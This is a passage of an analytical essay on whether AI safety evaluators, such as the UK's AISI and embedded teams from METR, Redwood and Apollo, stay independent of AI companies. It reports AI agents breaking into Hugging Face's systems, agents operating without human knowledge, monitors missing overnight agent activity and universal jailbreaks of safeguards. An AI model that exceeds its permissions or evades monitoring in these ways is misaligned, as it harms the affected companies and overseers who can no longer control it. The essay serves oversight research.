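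By 2026 he had also changed his mind about where technical safety research should be done. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalled that when he left DeepMind he expected to set most of this research aside, because he thought it belonged inside the companies. He now called that view "a bad take" and blamed his "AI lab blinders". He wrote that safety teams at AI companies tend to choose from a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of culture and "a dose of groupthink".

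His 2024 essay supports this recollection, because in it he contrasted direct technical research with the policy-motivated technical work he was doing at AISI. Two years outside the industry seem to have moved him further from its outlook. But he was already uneasy about company work when he left DeepMind, so selection accounts for at least part of his distance from that outlook. He also calls AISI his favourite job so far and left it for family reasons, so his change of view may owe as much to attachment to his colleagues there as to distance from his former ones.

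Shared blind spots may let industry influence a unit without making it lenient. A unit full of former company researchers could treat every company strictly and still run only the tests that companies would have thought of. This could happen even if nobody felt any loyalty to the companies, and the unit's reports would not reveal it.

### Matt Clifford's two roles

Hogarth could sell his shares, but selling shares doesn't remove the conflict of an official who works for an AI company. In September 2026 the British government had to defend such an arrangement at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research. ARIA doesn't test AI models for the government, but the government had appointed its chair, Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the advisory board of AISI's predecessor. He had also advised two prime ministers.

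Clifford's new job as Anthropic's managing director of international affairs became public on 2 September. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reported that he would handle the company's relations with governments outside North America and intended to stay on as ARIA's chair. Tom Brake, who runs the transparency group Unlock Democracy, argued that taking knowledge of such a sensitive policy from government to a company gave the company a huge advantage, Dnews reported in *Περιστρεφόμενες θύρες*.

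Two days later the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the minister for AI. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what safeguards protected ARIA's independence, what assessment officials had made, and how they would keep commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether they would consider any conflict too serious for recusal to solve.

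The science minister, McDonald (2026), answered on 18 September. Officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July, assessed the conflict and agreed measures in August. Clifford was to withdraw from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and there were safeguards against using ARIA's information to the company's advantage. Clifford decided on 6 September to step down, but he would stay until 6 November while the government arranged a successor.

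For those two months the department agreed further restrictions. ARIA could not enter any partnership with Anthropic. Clifford could not use his position to support the company's fundraising or public profile, and had to consider whether the company's public positions clashed with his duties. ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying the measures. McDonald expressed confidence in them, but asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the process.

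The committee had asked which conflicts would be too serious for recusal to resolve, and his letter named none. This was the committee's most useful question, because without a stated limit a department can approve almost any overlap by adding conditions. Earlier, when Clifford announced his departure, the committee's chair said that "questions remain", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

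Clifford said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work, but The Guardian, as Stan noted, reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Officials had thought the arrangement workable for a month, and it ended four days after the public heard of it. Neither the committee nor McDonald identified an ARIA decision that had favoured Anthropic, so the case is evidence about the government's judgement of conflicts rather than about Clifford's conduct.

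### Can a unit criticise companies whose help it needs?

Some critics, including people who work on AI safety, think the units depend too heavily on AI companies to judge them freely. They argue that companies decide whether, when and on what terms a unit may test a model, and that the units' staff share friends, assumptions and career prospects with the people they assess. They add that the units publish only some of their findings, so outsiders cannot check whether either problem has affected the results.

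The history of AISI's access supports the first part. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, persuaded OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to promise early access to their models. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that British officials then asked for the models' weights, and that the companies would not consider it. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained network, and they are the companies' most valuable property. Officials dropped the request once it was clear that they could run their tests through a chat interface. They concluded that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than pressing them and perhaps losing access.

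AISI won some protection in those talks. Researchers worried that a company able to watch the tests could adjust its model to pass them. The companies therefore agreed not to log AISI's testing or require testers to identify themselves. In return, AISI's testers would not enter classified information. Irving told TIME that AISI could hardly avoid wanting to preserve its relationships with the companies while access was voluntary. He said AISI would ask for the weights again, "more intensely", if it needed them.

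This dependence could soften a report even if the evaluator's loyalties had not changed. Suppose a bluntly worded report has a 10% chance of leading the company to withhold its models for a year, in which AISI would otherwise have found three serious flaws and told the company about them. Blunt wording would then reduce the expected number of flaws found by 0.3 (10% × 3). An evaluator who cared only about safety might choose milder words for that reason, and the company would benefit without having threatened anyone. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, this would count as capture only if the company had deliberately used its control over access to bring it about.

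The second part of the argument, about shared social and professional circles, draws on the channels that Kwak calls cultural capture. Critics say that an independent unit would have a different culture from the companies, mostly separate friendships and separate career paths. AISI doesn't have separate career paths, and one of its job adverts lists work with leading AI companies as an attraction. Politicians have links to the companies too. According to Dnews, Sunak, who created AISI, later took advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic.

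Defenders of the units reply that few people know how to test these models, and that financial regulators also hire from the industry they oversee. They object to inferring bias from someone's former housemates or employers and would rather examine the units' decisions. The critics answer that most of those decisions are confidential, so personal ties are often the only evidence outsiders have, and that such ties can make bias more likely without proving it.

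How much such ties raise the chance that an evaluator is lenient depends on how common they are among strict evaluators. Suppose 90% of lenient evaluators have friends at the companies they test, but so do 80% of strict ones, because the field is small. If an evaluator seemed equally likely to be lenient or strict, learning that she had such friends would raise the chance that she is lenient from 50% to about 53% (0.9 ÷ 1.7). In a larger field, where only 20% of strict evaluators had such friends, it would raise the chance to about 82%. The defenders are right that personal ties are weak evidence in AI at present, but this doesn't answer the argument about access.

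Critics and defenders also disagree about whether the units delay proper regulation. Critics think voluntary testing leaves the public to prove a model dangerous, when the company should have to prove it safe, and diverts effort from laws that would require this. Defenders point out that some AI laws already exist, and that legislators will find it easier to make testing compulsory if somebody already knows how to do it. If the defenders are right, a unit might reasonably accept weak terms for a few years, but the defence depends on the terms improving. A unit that still relied on companies' goodwill after governments could compel access would have much less excuse for mild reports.

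Earlier research on capture in AI looked at policy more broadly. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how the industry gains influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems governments discuss, and seven mentioned cultural capture through status. These are informed opinions about a whole field rather than observations of any unit's decisions, but they suggest examining which risks a unit chooses to test as well as how it reports the results.

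### AISI's findings against the companies

AISI has often published results unfavourable to the companies whose models it tests. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that AISI found universal jailbreaks (techniques that reliably defeat a model's safeguards) for every system it had tested. In joint tests, British and American evaluators found that users could routinely get around the safeguards on one version of Anthropic's Claude. AISI reported further poor results for models from Anthropic and OpenAI in August and September 2026.

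These findings rule out the crudest form of capture, in which a unit hides every fault. They are weaker evidence against subtler favouritism. A finding that every company's safeguards fail puts none of them at a disadvantage to its rivals, so a unit that wanted to stay on good terms with all of them could publish it with little risk. A finding that ranked one company clearly below the others would harm that company more and would therefore be better evidence of independence. TechUK also reports that AISI saw uneven progress between systems, which is closer to such a comparison.

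Some alarming results may help the company being tested. AISI found in 2026 that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human, who would usually need about 20 hours. Readers worried about crime would consider that unfavourable, but a customer who wanted a capable model for programming or for testing her own network might take it as a recommendation.

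Needing access to models could also lead an evaluation unit to favour the companies that supply them. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the company announced the model. Privileged access did not keep AISI silent, but we can't tell whether it would have written the same report if it had not needed Anthropic's next model.

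The published reports are only a selection. According to TIME, AISI often discloses neither its results nor whether companies have acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. It shares some research only with certain government agencies and companies. The UK government also has mixed aims for the trends report, which should both promote openness and guide collaboration with AI developers, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

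Selective publication can make severe problems look rarer than they are. Suppose a unit tests 20 models and finds severe problems in ten. If it publishes nine of the ten mild reports but only three of the ten severe ones, a quarter of the published reports describe severe problems, although half the models had them. The unit might be protecting companies, or it might be withholding the severe reports because they explain how to make a weapon. Outsiders can't tell which from the number of reports AISI has published, or from the fact that it has published nothing about a particular model.

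### Records that could settle the question

Someone with security clearance and no ties to the companies could learn far more from AISI's files than the public can from its website. Four kinds of record would be especially useful.

| Record | What to compare | Sign of favouritism | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished reports | Findings withheld and findings released on similar risks | The unit withholds embarrassing findings that pose no security risk | It had promised confidentiality before the test |
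| Drafts | Wording before and after the company comments | Repeated softening without new evidence | The company corrected real mistakes |
| Letters about access | Access before and after a critical report | The company delays access and later reports become milder | The next model was late, or safer |
| Severity ratings, with each assessor's past employers | Ratings of a former employer's models and of rivals' models | Leniency towards the former employer only | The assessor knows that company's models better |

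The severity ratings would allow the most direct test, provided that people with different backgrounds had rated the same results. In an invented example on the scale of 1 to 5, assessors who once worked for company A give its models an average of 2.9, while their colleagues give the same models 3.3, a gap of 0.4 points. The former employees also give other companies' models 3.4 when their colleagues give 3.6, so they are 0.2 points milder in general. Only the remaining 0.2 points of the gap are specific to company A and could reflect favouritism.

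A single unit could detect large effects this way but not small ones. If individual ratings are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.8, detecting a company-specific difference of 0.7 points, which would match the largest effect in the forensic experiment, takes about 41 ratings in each of the four groups for 80% power. Detecting the 0.2-point difference in the example would take about 500 per group. AISI had tested 16 models by early 2025, so it might reach 41 ratings per group if it rated several results for each model, but it probably couldn't reach 500 without pooling its records with those of other units.

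Assessors rate only the tests that somebody thought to run, so their ratings cannot reveal the problem Irving described. To look for it, a unit could ask specialists who had never worked for an AI company to write down what they would test, before showing them its own list. The tests that appear only on the outsiders' list might be impractical or naive, but if a good number proved worth running, the unit would know roughly how much its recruitment had narrowed its testing.

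## Can evaluators placed inside AI companies stay independent?

AISI has tested models while working outside the companies that built them. In 2026 several AI companies began giving embedded evaluators access to systems that normally only employees see. These evaluators can find problems that outside tests would miss, but they depend on the company for nearly all their evidence.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argued for placing evaluators inside AI companies in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company's own staff may have been using it for some time, so it could already have done harm inside the company. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it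 monitors every use of a model, and testers can't check those by asking the model more questions.

### METR's pilot at four companies

METR, a non-profit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. The pilot examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, the models' raw written reasoning, and confidential information about how staff used and monitored them.

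METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses METR's terms with the AI companies unusually openly. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what confidential information METR could publish. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. Under some earlier agreements, METR could not publish without a company's approval.

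The companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only where it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the pilot without public disclosure at any point before it had approved any of its information for publication. Readers therefore cannot tell from the four published names whether a fifth company joined, disliked what METR found and left.

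METR acknowledged that its reliance on strong working relationships with companies had affected the pilot. This reliance was one reason METR offered the silent exit, and it also made METR slower to contest redactions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, though it stood by its conclusions.

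This statement is better evidence of dependence than anything available about AISI's reports, because METR had little to gain by admitting it. It doesn't show that METR reached a wrong conclusion or that its staff had come to sympathise with the companies. Careful editors cut weak and marginal claims anyway. Readers can't tell whether the cuts favoured the companies without knowing whether METR also left out equally weak claims that flattered them. The decision to avoid comparisons is more troubling, because companies have most reason to fear them.

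### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

METR's next major assignment came after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, planned a two-day investigation at OpenAI but, according to Reuters, spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

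OpenAI redacted confidential information from the investigators' report. The investigators also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They praised the access they eventually received. They also said they had worried that developers might stop inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

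That worry extends beyond METR's own access. An investigator who never expected to return to OpenAI might still soften a sentence so that the next company to have an accident would invite an outside investigator.

The investigators also had little time for the amount of material. Mother Jones reports that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. A company can therefore limit an investigation by allowing too few days to read the documents, even if it hides none of them.

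METR and Redwood also ran a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August, each sending one researcher. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and supplied their devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could redact the broad summary released to the public. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, though they expected more openness in future.

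### Promises in September, bargaining in October

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to let embedded evaluators into Anthropic and said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access", and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the commitments but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings. Later that month, AI executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included independent evaluation but did not explain how it should work.

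Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty also placed a member of staff in DSIT. Anthropic said it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports.

Trust in an evaluator depends partly on money. Suppose an AI company pays an evaluation firm £1 million, and the firm's parent earns £20 million a year from other business with the same company (both figures are invented). A harsh report could then put the £20 million at risk as well as the fee. The evaluators might not know the size of the parent's contracts, but the managers who decide their budgets and promotions would. A firm that charged nothing for evaluations would have the same problem if its parent kept the other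 contracts.

In September, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Reuters reports that the letter called for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation.

The companies and evaluators seemed to understand independence differently during negotiations in October. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

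Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked and built a relationship with it.

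Under Anthropic's distinction, a new evaluator gets more freedom by establishing a good relationship with the company. It therefore has the most reason to be agreeable during its first assignments, when the company can also block its reports. By the time it can publish freely, it may have spent a year learning which findings cause trouble. Anthropic could reasonably object that an inexperienced evaluator might misunderstand a system or accidentally publish a secret, but it could correct factual errors by commenting on the report, without a right to approve it.

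### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. Embedded evaluators rely heavily on employees like him, who know where the records are and can explain what they mean.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says the allegations included passing material to an outside safety organisation. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said the breach went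 beyond what the three researchers had described publicly. It denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

The researchers gave a different account. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had told him what he had done wrong. He believed OpenAI had really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said the dismissals signalled to colleagues that they could be next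 if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a normal policy but prevents anyone from checking its claim. The researchers have an interest in how the public sees their dismissal. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, but their opinion is weak evidence because they had not seen the files either.

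Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. Six weeks later, OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR, though it covered less than METR had proposed.

The dismissals could make assessments harder even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees now know that the company has dismissed people over information it considers sensitive, but not exactly what those people did. An engineer who wants to keep her job will probably tell an assessor less than the rules allow, because she can't be sure where the limit is. OpenAI could reduce this problem by telling staff which disclosures are safe, without discussing the three researchers.

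### OpenAI's agreements in November

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce would examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

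The terms varied a good deal over the year. The table combines announcements from the evaluators and OpenAI with details from Reuters, CNA, Mother Jones, Mowshowitz and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies | 16 February to 16 March | Internal models, their raw reasoning and confidential information | Companies could redact or leave silently, but not approve the public report |
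| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | Three researchers, six days | Transcripts and other records of the agents' behaviour | OpenAI redacted confidential information |
| METR and Redwood on monitoring | Two researchers, three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Public summary only; evaluators could not disclose redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, code and training records; staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo may suggest names | Two public reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information |
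| METR at OpenAI, from November | First phase covers one large training run | Saved versions of the model, training and test results, monitoring records | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, alignment tests and researchers whom OpenAI approves | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
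| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers on site | Inner workings of models, studied with Goodfire's own software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Journalists covering the November agreements wrote mostly about access and little about who was paying. Knowing who pays would be especially useful in Goodfire's case, because its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values something besides money, but it might reasonably hope for another such offer.

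Apollo Research published the most detailed terms. OpenAI may withhold information that is technically hard to provide, would create a security risk or is valuable intellectual property, and it may redact evidence from Apollo's reports. But it has agreed not to withhold or redact anything merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the pilot. They should at least stop readers from mistaking missing evidence for a finding of no problems.

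### Does the access match the pledge?

Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and only two of the four seemed to be allowed to speak to employees. OpenAI's announcement is consistent with her reading. In it, OpenAI mentions discussions with researchers in general terms, but promises them only to Apollo and Transluce when describing the individual assessments.

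Other critics objected to what the assessments would cover. Mowshowitz pointed out that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments, which he regards as an embedded evaluator's main task. Amodei had said that outside evaluators would check this at Anthropic. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment was narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI could often approve individual members of the assessors' teams.

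Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he saw assessors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen the relationships over time and that the industry had no standards for embedded evaluations yet. Assessors could also ask to speak to people not on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's claim that the access would help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

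The companies also have a serious argument about trade secrets. An employee with wide access usually works for one AI company at a time, but an evaluator may visit that company in spring and a rival in autumn, or leave to work for the rival. According to Reuters, the companies were discussing whether employees should watch embedded teams and whether to bar an evaluator placed at one company from working at another at the same time. With the companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations, even a small leak could be extremely expensive.

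However, each of these precautions would also affect the evaluation. An engineer may be less willing to describe a problem while a colleague from another department is watching. An evaluation organisation that can work at only one company at a time has more to lose if that company ends the arrangement, and fewer chances to learn about other companies' normal practices.

Protecting secrets is a good reason to keep laptops in the building, and perhaps to limit access to Slack, where people discuss every project, but it is a weaker reason to let the company choose whom the evaluator interviews. An engineer on the approved list can reveal a trade secret as easily as one who isn't, and the evaluator has promised confidentiality in either case. But choosing the interviewees gives the company much more influence over what the evaluator learns.

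"Employee-like" is also a vague standard, since many employees cannot see most of their company's systems. In October, METR proposed a more precise standard of access comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions, including access to the code for training models. The November agreements give assessors some of the same resources, which none of the companies had to offer. But OpenAI's assessors cannot message whoever might know the answer to a question, as an employee studying it normally could.

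### Four months inside the company

In the second invented case, the evaluator's organisation places him at an AI company for four months. The company could influence his report even if he never came to think like the people around him.

Suppose an evaluator is assessing the system that monitors the company's AI agents. Twenty engineers work on it, and five of them know that it sometimes misses agents working overnight. If he interviewed six of the 20 at random, he would have an 87% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the company instead gave him a list of ten approved people, only one of whom knew about the problem, and he interviewed six of them at random, the chance would fall to 60%. The manager who drew up the list might have done this without meaning to hide anything, by choosing senior engineers who explain the design well and forgetting those who handle overnight failures.

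He could ask to add names to the list, but he would have to know whom to ask for. If an engineer not on the list approached him, Apollo's terms would require him to involve the company before they had a substantive conversation. An engineer who knew about the overnight problem might decide to keep quiet, especially after the dismissals at OpenAI.

Suppose an approved engineer does tell the evaluator about it. Apollo cannot publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo establishes the finding independently. The evaluator would therefore look for the missing agents in the company's records. If those records were outside the agreed scope, he would need the attestation. If the company refused, he could report the refusal and how it limited his conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but not that the system failed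 at night.

There is a reasonable case for this rule, since the engineer could be mistaken or describing a problem the company had fixed months ago. A newspaper would also want to confirm such a story before printing it, but it could look for a second source anywhere, while the evaluator mostly has to look in places the company has opened to him.

The company's lawyers might also want to see the draft. In November, California sued OpenAI, citing the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A company facing such a lawsuit has legal as well as commercial reasons to read an assessor's findings closely and interpret "confidential" broadly.

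By the fourth month, the evaluator's organisation will probably be thinking about its next assignment. Only a few leading AI companies can offer it work, while OpenAI has four assessors and could manage without one. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. The evaluator might contest the most important redactions and let the others go, much as METR did in its pilot. His loyalty to his own organisation could therefore lead him to favour the company.

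Embedded evaluators' identity might drift as well. The forensic experts leaned towards a new client within minutes, and the experts lent to the European Commission seemed to lose much of their loyalty to it after they left. If embedded evaluators are similar, they will write their reports when their attachment to the company is strongest, and might judge it more critically a few months later. No study has tested this on AI evaluators.

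Apollo's team of six offers some protection against identifying with the company. An evaluator working there alone may socialise only with its employees, while six colleagues can spend time together and question one another's explanations. The team offers less protection against the incentive to please the company, because all six work for an organisation that wants to be invited back.

The access that critics want might increase the risk of drift. An evaluator with a Slack account and permission to speak to anyone would learn much more, but he would also read the staff's jokes, hear about their late nights and make friends. An evaluator who had an escort and could speak only to approved staff would form fewer attachments but hear mostly the company's explanations. Banks and nuclear power stations have had inspectors on site for years and face the same tension. A company still could not fairly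 cite drift as a reason to restrict access, because even an independent evaluator can't report overnight failures he never learns about.

Evaluators may soon learn how justified their fear of losing access is. OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, and OpenAI and METR still have to agree on the scope of their second one. If an evaluator publishes a critical first report and the next assessment still goes ahead on the planned terms, other evaluators will have less reason to soften their own reports. If the next assessment is scaled back or never happens, other evaluators will probably write more cautiously, even if the company has an innocent reason.

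## Which safeguards limit drift, and what do they cost?

Each safeguard addresses only some causes of bias, and most cost money, reduce expertise or make recruitment harder. An evaluator who softens a report because his organisation wants to be invited back needs a different remedy from one who has grown fond of the engineers he is assessing. Having someone other than the company pay him and choose his next assignment would give him less reason to please it, but he might like its engineers just as much. Moving him to a new company every few weeks would limit friendships, but he would also learn less about how anything works.

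### Before the placement

A host can start by choosing the expert carefully. Officials lent to the European Commission seem to have brought most of their views with them, so the choice of person may matter more than anything the host does later. An evaluation unit could ask a company to propose several engineers and then choose among them, so that the company couldn't just send its most loyal one. The drawback is a smaller pool, because a company that disliked the arrangement could refuse to lend anyone.

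Hosts also have to decide how many people from industry they can absorb at once. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was expanding its bank supervision group by 18%. The Federal Reserve's *FRB New York Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009) warned that many recruits had valuable industry experience but might need time to develop "a supervisory perspective". People probably learn that perspective from colleagues, so a unit with ten new engineers from industry for every experienced evaluator might struggle to teach it.

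Experts usually have to declare their financial interests, but a declaration has no effect until somebody acts on it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined this safeguard at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises the largest American banks. GAO's *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019) reports that the OCC reviews its staff's declarations and recuses people with conflicts. But the full audit, *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), found that the OCC had no policy of checking data on possible conflicts when it picked a team to examine a bank.

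Disclosure to the public can even backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, people estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers were paid more when the estimates were accurate, others when they were high. Advisers paid for high estimates inflated their advice, and inflated it more when the estimators knew how they were paid. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice too little and did worse than those who didn't know. The advisers may have felt that a warning made exaggeration fair, or they may have exaggerated to offset the expected discount.

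The estimators had no other adviser, but a manager who learns that an engineer owns shares in a company can give the work to someone else. This makes private disclosure to a manager much more useful than a note at the end of a report. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments of companies.

Selling shares removes the financial interest, as Ian Hogarth's agreement with the British government did for his stake in Anthropic. The expert bears the cost, which in his case ran to millions of dollars. An engineer on secondment may not be able to sell, because she doesn't yet own the shares that will vest while she is away. Her company could instead promise her a fixed sum in cash, so that nothing she wrote would change what she received, but the company would still decide on her next promotion.

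### A randomised trial of pollution auditors

The best evidence that changing the terms of an assessor's work can change the findings comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants likely to cause heavy pollution have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, so it could shop around for a favourable report. Auditors were supposed to visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution, but they usually charged less than the measurements cost to take, which suggests that they often didn't take them all.

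Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, reported a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw left 240 plants under the old system and put 233 under a new one, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
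- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of proper measurement.
- Technicians from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's own.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the technicians'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

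Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, which looked less suspicious than very clean ones. Plants under the new system also polluted less. Around six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system, and the dirtiest plants had cut the most.

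Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its reports were more truthful under the new terms, so the improvement can't have come only from the scheme attracting more honest firms. This is encouraging for secondments because it suggests that a host can get better reports from the same people.

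Under the old system, in which the plant chose and paid its auditor, nearly three audits in ten were false despite several safeguards. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and a firm caught filing false reports could lose its licence. Auditors also sent their reports to the regulator as well as to the plant, so the plant could not withhold a bad one. These rules may have prevented something worse.

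The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Without repeat measurements, a plant could have bribed its randomly assigned auditor. Without random assignment, auditors would still have gained from being known as lenient. If the fee had been too low, an honest auditor could not have afforded to do the work. They found some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year, but that evidence was not experimental.

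The new fee was 21,000 rupees higher than plants under the old system reported paying on average, and the repeat visits also needed funding. Most of the extra money probably paid for work that auditors had been skipping, since Duflo and colleagues estimated that taking all the measurements instead of none would cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit.

Three differences make the results hard to transfer to AI. A technician can remeasure pollution to check a reading, but rating the severity of a dangerous answer is partly a matter of judgement. The law also let the regulator close a plant that submitted no audit (though about 30% of the plants still failed to submit one each year), while the leading AI companies mostly choose whether to let evaluators in. Finally, many of the Gujarat auditors must have known that their readings were false, whereas an evaluator may sincerely come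 to see things as the company does. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found that rewards for accuracy did little to correct people who believed their own biased judgements, so the trial is good evidence that better incentives reduce lying but weaker evidence that they would correct such an evaluator.

### Who should pay for an AI evaluation?

METR and Apollo Research have taken opposite positions on accepting money from AI companies. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept large amounts of free model use from the companies, as well as the access it needs to do its work.

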